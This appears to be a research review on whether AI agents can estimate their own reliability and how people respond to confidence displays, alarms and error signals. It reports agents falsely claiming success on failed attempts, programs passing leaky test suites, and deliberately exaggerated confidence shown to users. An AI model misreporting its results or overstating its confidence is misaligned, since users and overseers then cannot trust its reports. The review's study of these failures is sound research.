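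In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to control a robot and reported whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra reported failure on 70% of its failed attempts, while two systems using Claude Opus models did so on 37% and 29%. The three systems falsely claimed success on 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts, respectively. The remaining failed attempts ended without a verdict, which can happen when an agent exhausts its budget. A cue that appeared only when the agent reported failure would miss both the false claims of success and the attempts without a verdict.

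Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, found better discrimination in simulated household tasks. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, attempted 100 tasks and afterwards listed which requirements they had met. Their confidence in these lists had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.86. Recalibration reduced the ECE for every model, so adjusted scores could support useful cues in this setting. However, the scores measure confidence that the list is accurate, so a model can be highly confident and still report that it failed. A warning system would need both the list and the confidence.

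The household agents also made confident mistakes during tasks. In one run, the simulator made the robot drop a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The agent concluded from the robot's empty hand that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor. When an agent wrongly reported progress but kept its forecast of the final result, its confidence in that forecast tended to rise.

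*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for estimates that agents make after finishing a task. Five openly available models searched the web to answer difficult questions and gave their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no confidence measure exceeded 0.60. The agents often dropped one line of search for another, so their early confidence applied to approaches they didn't end up using.

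On average, 62% of the attempts failed. Applying Li and colleagues' reported rates to 100 attempts gives roughly these numbers:

| Cue appears if confidence is below | When | Failures with a cue | Failures without a cue | Successes with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Halfway | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.8 | At the end | 29 | 33 | 2 |
| 0.9 | Halfway | 60 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.9 | At the end | 47 | 15 | 6 |

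At the end of an attempt, a threshold of 0.7 would catch at most the 29 failures caught at 0.8, because the models were still overconfident. But their scores ranked the attempts well, so raising the threshold to 0.9 catches many more failures with a modest increase in unnecessary cues. Halfway through an attempt, a threshold of 0.9 flags almost every attempt.

Several differences could explain the gap between this AUROC of 0.85 and Kaddour and colleagues' results. When a search agent fails, it often hasn't found a page that confirms its answer, so it has a reason for doubt, whereas a wrong program can look complete. Good estimates are still possible in coding, since three of Li and colleagues' models reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of command-line tasks. Those agents could run commands and see the results, while the estimating agents on SWE-bench Pro could only read.

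### Difficult tasks and failed attempts

An agent can get a good AUROC by recognizing difficult tasks, even if it cannot tell whether a particular attempt has gone wrong. Hathidara (2026) separated these abilities in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* by having an agent attempt the same task several times.

The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At every step, it stated how confident it was that it would eventually succeed. Training then used a calibration reward similar to Damani and colleagues', but based on the outcome of the whole attempt instead of a single answer.

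Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence dropped from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, which an overall drop in confidence would not cause. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

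The improvement came from better ranking of tasks. When Hathidara compared different tasks, early AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although the increase was statistically significant for only one of the four versions. AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task did not change significantly from the original 0.61. In a second game, TextWorld, training improved this distinction during the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

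Such an agent could help a user decide which tasks to hand over. It would be less useful for warning that an attempt at a normally easy task had gone wrong, which is when the user has the least reason to be watching.

### Whether capability improves self-prediction

The evidence that more capable models predict their own success better is mixed. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on short Python tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. In the household tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed more tasks and judged their progress more accurately than Sol and Sonnet, which rank above them in their families. The accuracy of the models' self-assessments therefore followed their performance on these tasks more closely than their general ranking.

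Some apparent self-knowledge may be general knowledge about which tasks are hard for AI models. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's difficulty estimates predict another model's performance about as well as they predict its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studied how well models predict their own behavior, such as flattering the user, and found no detectable improvement from small models to leading ones. The leading models' predictions matched the smaller models' behavior about as well as they matched the leading models' own.

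An estimate of a task's general difficulty can help identify where an agent is likely to fail, even if the agent doesn't know its own particular strengths and weaknesses. But such an estimate would miss weaknesses peculiar to one model, and it may also fail on new combinations of familiar work. In *MIRROR* (2026), models that predicted their performance well in single subjects could not predict it on tasks that combined several.

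More capable models may also make mistakes that are harder to recognize. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (July 2026) had two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, audit short programs they had written themselves. All the programs had passed a weak set of tests, but some failed a more thorough one. The models' scores separated wrong programs from right ones with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64, respectively. When the same models audited programs written by a much smaller model, their AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.79.

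This difference could reflect leniency toward their own work, so Zhang had each model judge the other's programs as well. The AUROC stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 whichever model did the judging, so the low scores were tied to the programs rather than the judge. The comparison neither established nor ruled out that models have particular difficulty judging their own errors. Most of the wrong programs had no correct counterpart for the same task, so the models may partly have been recognizing difficult tasks rather than faulty code. Zhang treats the experiment as exploratory, and it covers only two models on simple Python problems. If the pattern holds more widely, subtler errors could offset better judgment, and an agent might not get better at flagging its own failures as it becomes more capable.

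## How people respond to a system's stated confidence and to its silence

The damage from a poor reliability estimate depends on how people respond to the resulting cues. When a cue fails to appear, someone who checks every answer loses little, but someone who has stopped checking has no other protection against the error. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with alarms, which either sound or stay silent, and with confidence displays, which attach a score to every answer.

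### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) distinguishes two reactions to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to do nothing as long as it stays silent. Research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second tendency.

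In principle, people's compliance with alarms should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and their reliance on silence should depend on how rarely faults occur without an alarm. False alarms would then weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance on silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students kept a drifting target centered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. One of these alarms gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The researchers told participants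 which kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | Seconds to respond to a true alarm | Sensitivity d′ in detecting failures | Share of the alarm's mistakes that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 | – |
| Perfect | 0.41 | 3.20 | – |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 | 35% |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 | 2.61 | 5% |

Participants responded to the miss-prone alarm as quickly as to the perfect one, so misses did not reduce compliance. But participants with the miss-prone alarm stopped relying on its silence and watched the gauge themselves. Their average tracking error rose to 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm.

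False alarms weakened both reactions. Participants took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. Their tracking error was already 243 before any alarm sounded, so they were also watching the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that false alarms harm the other task more than misses do.

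Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower trust in the whole device because people notice them at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. The interruptions may also have disturbed the tracking. If trust calibration cues are often false, they could likewise make users slower to act on the correct ones and distract them from their own work.

### Complacency

Participants in that experiment caught 95% of the failures their alarm missed, but they knew it would miss some, and it missed four out of five. People do much worse when they have less reason to check for failures themselves.

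In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the software detected one, it turned on a red light and fixed the problem. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault. For some participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

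The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. After the fourth block, participants with the alternating software caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant software still caught far fewer. The researchers call this complacency. They had told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and to watch for malfunctions it missed, so a general warning was not enough to prevent complacency.

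Participants whose software always missed seven malfunctions were about as complacent as those whose software always missed two. This suggests that unchanging performance made people more complacent than good performance did, although the subgroups were small. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, participants who had used the constant version improved but still did worse than the others.

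Complacency also depends on what else people have to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was constant.

People usually hand a task to an AI because they want to do something else, so users of trust calibration cues are likely to be busy. In the earlier example with 1,000 tasks, imperfect cues lowered the number of successes if they led a watchful user to stop watching. The flight simulation makes that a realistic concern, but it did not compare people who had an alarm with people who had none, so it does not measure how much introducing cues would reduce watchfulness.

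### Alarms for rare faults

Most of a good alarm's warnings can still be false if the fault it detects is rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* argues that car collisions are so uncommon that only a small proportion of warnings will precede an actual collision, even if the system detects most dangers and has a low false alarm rate.

If a fault occurs in a share p of cases, and the alarm sounds in a share h of those cases and a share f of all others, then

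share of alarms that are true = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a fault occurs on one trip in 1,000, and the alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of trips without a fault. In 100,000 trips, it would give 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Silence would be misleading on only one of 98,902 silent trips. If the alarm detected half of the faults, a fault would occur on only about one silent trip in 2,000. Few drivers would meet enough faults to tell the two detectors apart. With either one, they would learn from experience to doubt the alarms and trust the silence, although the weaker detector would miss 50 times as many faults.

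The argument matters less where the AI often fails, as the coding agents did on difficult software problems, and more as an AI improves. If failures become rarer and the false cue rate stays the same, a growing share of cues will be false, so the reliability estimate has to improve along with the AI's performance.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display gives users a graded signal in every case and lets them decide when to worry. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested one with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A decision aid based on a neural network helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its continually updated confidence.

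Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Those who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response did not work.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing people an AI's confidence affected only their trust in it. In 40 cases each, 72 online workers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, they decided whether to replace it with the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar cases. These figures came from a real model whose confidence the researchers had found to be well calibrated.

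Participants who saw the confidence score chose the AI's prediction more often when the score was above 80%. Those who did not see it relied on the AI about equally at all confidence levels. Showing the score had a similar effect when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. But it did not significantly change the accuracy of the final decisions.

The likely reason is that participants' own judgment was less accurate than the AI's at every level of confidence. Overall, they were right 65% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 75% of the time. In Okamura and Yamada's terms, P_man was below P_auto even when the AI was unsure, so on average there was no over-trust to warn against. When the AI was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so the display could prevent few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had tried to give some participants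 an advantage by withholding a person's marital status from the AI, but this lowered the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the final decisions did not improve.

### Confidence that does not match performance

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately showed people the wrong confidence. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence differed among three groups of 42:

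| Average confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (matching) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

A mismatch of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit. People accepted more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct advice when it was underconfident. Most participants who saw mismatched confidence thought it was appropriate, and they trusted the AI about as much as the group that saw accurate figures did.

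Their failure to notice is understandable, because even someone who kept careful records would need many answers to detect a ten-point gap. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its observed accuracy after n answers is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), so a ten-point gap is twice the standard error only after about 84 answers.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave 126 other people more help during practice, telling them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and giving them feedback on every answer. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then identified the problem.

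Knowing that the AI was miscalibrated did not help participants use it better. If an AI overstates its confidence by ten points, users should ideally subtract ten points and otherwise use its advice as before. Participants also lost trust in its predictions, even though these were as accurate as before. With the overconfident AI, they accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve. The comparison with unaided participants spans two experiments, so it is weaker than the comparisons within each one. It still suggests that designers should recalibrate the confidence scores rather than expect users to correct for a known bias.

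### Accepting right and wrong advice

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), examined how an AI's stated confidence affects people's response to each piece of advice. Their 184 participants answered each of 20 logic puzzles twice, before and after seeing advice from a scripted AI that was right on ten. On eight puzzles, the AI stated high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven it did the reverse, and on the other five it stated medium confidence.

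In one study, an AI's advice improved participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its stated confidence matched whether the advice was right, and by 2 points when it did not. People often gave up a right answer after confident wrong advice, and they often kept a wrong answer after hesitant right advice. The odds ratio for the second error was 5.96 when the AI's confidence was low and 0.53 when it was high, where a value above 1 means that people rejected right advice more often than they accepted it.

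The study calls the matching cases "calibrated", but it mainly tested discrimination. High confidence always meant a right answer in the matching cases and a wrong answer in the others. Few real systems are this extreme, so the 18-point gap is closer to an upper limit than to the effect of an ordinary miscalibrated score. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

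Participants' ratings were a poor guide to whether the AI's confidence was accurate. On a four-point scale, they rated the advice's usefulness at 2.21 when confidence matched correctness and 2.09 when it did not. The level of confidence made a much larger difference, with ratings of 2.48 when it was high and 1.87 when it was low. A developer who relied on user satisfaction would therefore have more reason to make an AI sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

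### Losing trust and regaining it

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. But Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* that the study did not examine how misleading confidence affects users over time.

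Dhuliawala and colleagues studied this with a betting game. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw an invented question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment and then learned the result. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and gave higher confidence to most of its right answers than to its wrong ones. For one group, however, it gave wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence in rounds 11 to 15.

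Average bets in this group were about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw no such failures. Five right answers given with low confidence reduced bets much less. The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Correct judgments, up to round 40 | Correct judgments, after round 40 | Winnings from round 19 on |
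|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident failure had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five such failures, participants almost fully recovered their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still bet less. Since a bet won or lost the same amount, someone who was right 90% of the time would have maximized their expected winnings by always betting ten cents. The lower bets therefore reflect caution that persisted after people had relearned how to judge the AI.

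Some of that caution was reasonable, because a third of the answers had been confidently wrong by the fifteenth round and participants could not know that the problem was over. The recovery was also slow only relative to the length of the game, which averaged 6.7 minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that longer breaks between uses might weaken the effect.

The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. In a version that mixed trivia and mathematics, the AI failed confidently in only one subject, but bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and 0.53 cents in the other. A few confident failures in a weak area could therefore make people under-trust an AI where it is reliable.

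These participants reacted strongly to five failures, while most of Li and colleagues' participants overlooked a ten-point bias. The betting game made each failure obvious because the AI had stated high confidence and participants saw the correct result immediately. A general bias shows only in the average over many answers. In everyday use, people may learn of a failure late or never, in which case even a serious mistake would not reduce their trust.

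### Telling people about an AI's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether prior information helps lay users judge an AI. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a map of the areas that influenced that score, and a reliability score. The reliability score was a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, based on a comparison of the network's internal processing of the image with its processing of training images.

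Four groups of participants first saw either no examples, confident examples, unconfident examples or both kinds. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot. All participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference. Only the information about the AI's limits reliably affected the ratings of individual cases, and that effect was inconsistent across measures. The match between trust and performance did not improve over the 15 cases, which is not surprising because participants never saw the true diagnoses and so could not find out when the AI had been wrong.

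Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Which of five sets of cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and measured performance, and the prior information added about 3%. But measured performance differed among the sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had reported the same trust. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings, which is better evidence of how much people noticed the differences in performance.

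### Tests with a real self-estimate

In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled when the signal would be wrong. Dixon and colleagues scripted the alarm's mistakes, Li and colleagues set the AI's average confidence, and the betting game and the logic puzzles used simulated AIs. In the drone experiment, the software received the correct reliability. This control lets researchers identify causes, but real systems' estimates tend to fail on particular kinds of input, such as new subtypes in clear photographs, and people might learn to recognize only some of these patterns.

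Other studies used a real model but tested only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues showed the score of a well-calibrated model in every case, so they tested neither poor estimates nor cues that appear selectively. Ventura and colleagues used a real and fallible reliability score, but they collected ratings instead of observing whether people acted on the AI's assessment.

Fukuchi and Yamada's Pred-RC comes closest to a direct test, because a real network's fallible score helped determine when cues appeared. However, its evaluation compared selective cues with randomly timed ones, so it does not isolate what happens when a high score on a wrong answer suppresses a cue.

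There is little direct evidence on cues based on an AI's fallible estimate of its own reliability. A fuller test would randomly assign people to work without cues, with cues based on the AI's measured reliability, or with cues based on its own estimate. Participants would have another task to do at the same time, as in the work of Parasuraman and colleagues, and the test would last long enough for complacency to develop. The most important measure would be how often people who get cues catch the AI's mistakes when no cue appears, compared with people who never had cues.

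## Judging an error signal by its usefulness to the person deciding

An error signal is anything that marks an AI's output as possibly wrong, such as a low confidence score or an alert about an unfamiliar image. Researchers usually judge these signals by how well they detect the AI's errors. But a warning doesn't help a user who would have noticed the error anyway, so a signal that detects more errors can be less useful than one that detects fewer.

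### Two signals compared

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. A user without any signal would notice 60 of these errors and overlook the other 40. The designers can add one of two signals, each of which also flags 90 of the 900 right outputs:

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 70 | 40 |
| Flagged errors the user would notice anyway | 60 | 10 |
| Flagged errors the user would overlook | 10 | 30 |
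| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Errors caught by user and signal together | 70 | 90 |

Signal A predicts errors much better than signal B, as measured by AUROC. But the user catches 60 errors alone, and A adds only 10 to that total, while B adds 30. A signal that reacts to the same things as the user, such as a blurred photograph, resembles A. To add more, as B does, it has to react to problems the user can't see.

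B's advantage lasts only while the user keeps checking the outputs B doesn't flag. A user who relies on the flags alone catches 70 errors with A and 40 with B. B leaves 50 of the noticeable errors unflagged, so a user who still notices a share s of them catches 40 + 50s errors in total. That total exceeds A's 70 only when s is above 60%.

An error signal adds less when human and AI errors rarely overlap, because people can then catch most of the AI's errors themselves. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture. A signal that flagged these 76 errors would predict errors well but give most of the radiologists no new information. A signal would be more useful for errors that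 the AI and the radiologists share, which a count of disagreements leaves out.

### The value of a signal

The value of a signal is the improvement in expected payoff for a person who uses it well:

value of S = R(H, S) − R(H)

Here S is the signal, H is what the person knows without it, and R is the highest expected payoff achievable with the information in brackets. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the marginal value of information. It is never negative, because a person who uses signals well can ignore a bad one.

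In the example, suppose that each flag adds a minute of checking, except on errors the user would have looked into anyway. Signal A then adds 100 minutes (90 false flags and 10 true ones) and catches 10 more errors, so it is worth using only if an overlooked error wastes more than 10 minutes. Signal B adds 120 minutes and catches 30 more errors, so it is worth using if an overlooked error wastes more than four minutes. If an overlooked error wastes six minutes, B saves the user 30 × 6 − 120 = 60 minutes, while A is worth nothing because the user would do better to ignore it.

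Amin and colleagues prove that a signal's value to someone who already has other information can be any multiple of its value on its own, from zero upwards. The multiple is close to zero when the signal repeats what the person already knows. It can be very large when, for example, a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's justifies treatment alone, but the two together do.

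Information also has no value unless it could change what someone does. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a disease at 30%, and a radiologist's opinion lowers it to 10%. If treating a sick patient and leaving a healthy one untreated each earn one point, treatment makes sense only above 50%. The patient goes untreated either way, so the opinion has no value. If treating a sick patient earns five points instead, the threshold drops to about 17%. The opinion then changes the decision from treating to not treating, which raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.9.

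Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, used five radiologists' recorded readings of 500 chest X-rays to compare how much a reading improves an AI's prediction with how much it improves the resulting decision. The same calculation applies to any source of information, including an error signal. When false alarms and misses were weighted equally, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to be worth more to the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a miss, the readings had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Even among the tenth of cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed most, 97% of readings would not have changed the decision.

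The difference affects which cases someone should review when time is short. With equal costs and time to review 10% of the X-rays, choosing cases by the expected effect on the decision raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing them by how much the reading should improve the prediction raised it by 4.6 points, barely more than the 3.9 points from choosing at random. Even random review helped a lot, so the AI was evidently weak at these tasks, and review would improve accuracy less with a stronger one.

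### Costs and the threshold for a cue

Okamura and Yamada's rule shows a cue when the AI's chance of success is below the user's, which treats the user's effort as free. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, include the cost of effort. A right decision earns one point, a wrong one loses β points, and doing the task by hand costs λ points. If p is the AI's chance of being right, the expected payoffs are:

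- Accepting the AI's answer: p − β(1 − p)
- Doing the task by hand: P_man − β(1 − P_man) − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

p ≥ P_man − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose the user succeeds 90% of the time (P_man = 0.90) and the effort subtracts 0.2 points. If an error loses one point, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.2/2 = 0.80, so the user should accept answers somewhat less reliable than their own. If an error loses nine points, the threshold rises to 0.88. The threshold approaches P_man as errors become more serious, and equals it when effort subtracts nothing.

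This formula also explains why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate. Below the threshold, the user does the task anyway, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't matter. An AI that is worse on those cases but confidently right on more of the others can save the user work. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximize the team's payoff, assuming a user who is always right but loses half a point for each task done by hand. On data constructed to illustrate the idea, this training lowered one classifier's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's actual payoff from 0.59 to 0.65.

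On all four real datasets, however, the team's actual payoff fell. For credit risk and repeat offending, it dropped to 0.50, exactly what this user would get by doing every task alone. Training had apparently produced a classifier that was never confident enough for anyone to rely on. The argument is sound in principle, but these experiments give little evidence that training for teamwork helps in practice.

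### The value people actually get

R assumes perfect use of the available information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed a way to compare this ideal with what people achieve. They consider someone who makes a judgment, sees the AI's recommendation and chooses between the two. The baseline is the payoff from always following whichever is better overall, the person or the AI. The benchmark is the payoff from the best possible choice in each case. The difference,

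Δ = benchmark − baseline

is the most that combining the two can add.

Suppose a user and an AI answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 80 and the user on 70. They disagree on 30, of which the AI gets 20 right and the user 10. The baseline is 80. If the available information is enough to tell who is right, the benchmark is 90, so Δ is 10.

If the user follows the AI in 15 of the 30 disagreements, and the AI is right in 13 of those, the user ends with 81 right answers and achieves a tenth of the possible gain. Guo, Wu and colleagues divide the other nine tenths into two losses. Someone who also followed the AI 15 times, but chose those cases perfectly, would get 85 right. The five answers between 85 and 90 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely or too often. The four between 81 and 85 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the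 wrong cases. Advice to trust the AI more could recover only the reliance loss, because reducing the discrimination loss requires a signal that helps the user tell which cases the AI gets right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalyzed earlier experiments in this way. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, so even perfect use of both judgments would have added little. In another, people answering law school admission test questions with the AI did better than either did alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The original experimenters suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, however, the reliance loss was minor, and most of the shortfall came from people following the AI on the wrong questions.

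People can also leave much of a signal's value unused. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Two AIs were about equally accurate, but one also used two features that participants saw only under meaningless labels. By the researchers' measure, this AI had more than twice as much to add to people's own estimates (4.6 percentage points of error against 2.0). Yet it reduced their error only slightly more, by 6.2 points against 6.0. The gap widened when the display highlighted where the AI's estimate contained information that people lacked, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points.

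One reason for such losses is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease (odds of 1 to 4), and a positive test multiplies the odds by four, which makes the chance 50%. An AI that has read the same test also reports 50%. A doctor who treats this as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. In Amin and colleagues' model, assistance makes decisions worse when the harm from this mistake exceeds the value of what the AI adds. Similarly, if an error signal responds to blur in an image that the user has already noticed, the user could count the blur twice as a reason to doubt the output.

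### Human-aligned calibration

Even if an AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, a rational person may not be able to use it to make the best decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove this for decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient. In that example, confidence is the estimated chance that treatment will help, and they assume that a rational doctor who treats at given levels of confidence would also treat if either the doctor's own confidence or the AI's were higher.

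The following numbers, invented for illustration, show how this can go wrong. The four groups are equally large, and each percentage is the share of patients whom treatment helps:

| | AI's confidence 40% | AI's confidence 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor confident | 70% | 40% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since treatment helps 40% of the patients in the first column and 60% in the second. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since treatment helps 45% of patients when the doctor is less confident and 55% when the doctor is more confident. The best policy is to treat only the two groups in which treatment helps 80% and 70% of patients, which is right 75% of the time. But under this policy, a confident doctor must treat when the AI's confidence is 40% and not treat when it is 60%. A doctor who never treats less in response to higher confidence can be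 right at most 70% of the time.

An AI's confidence is human-aligned when the chance of benefit never falls as either the AI's or the person's confidence rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that a rational person can then make optimal decisions. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would report 10% and 80% to a doubtful doctor, and 70% and 40% to a confident one. The software needs the doctor's confidence before it can display its own.

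Across decisions by 471 people on four tasks, people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the task where the AI's confidence was best aligned with their own. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers advised caution about their conclusions.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a follow-up experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 of 65 cards, guessed the color of a card drawn from the whole pile, and could revise their guess after seeing a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the better choice, participants with a well-aligned AI corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often.

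The biased samples also changed what participants knew, so that comparison does not fully isolate the effect of alignment. Another group saw the same kind of samples as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had realigned the AI's confidence. These participants made the better choice only about two percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. The adjustment had reduced the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12, so a more thorough one might help more.

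*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that a fixed rule for combining several calibrated predictions can still be less accurate than the least accurate predictor. To rule that out, designers need to know more about how the predictions relate to each other, and they can't learn this from the AI's calibration.

### Deliberately uncalibrated advice

If people underuse good advice, exaggerating its confidence might improve their decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks, including dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, compared with 64% to 73% for individuals. The researchers modeled how people react to advice. According to that model, final answers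 would improve most if the displayed confidence were strongly exaggerated.

Final accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for photographs of cities, compared with the honest display. The gains were larger where the advice was more accurate, which suggests that exaggeration mainly reduced the reliance loss, by getting people to follow an adviser who was usually better than they were. It gave them no new way to recognize the adviser's mistakes.

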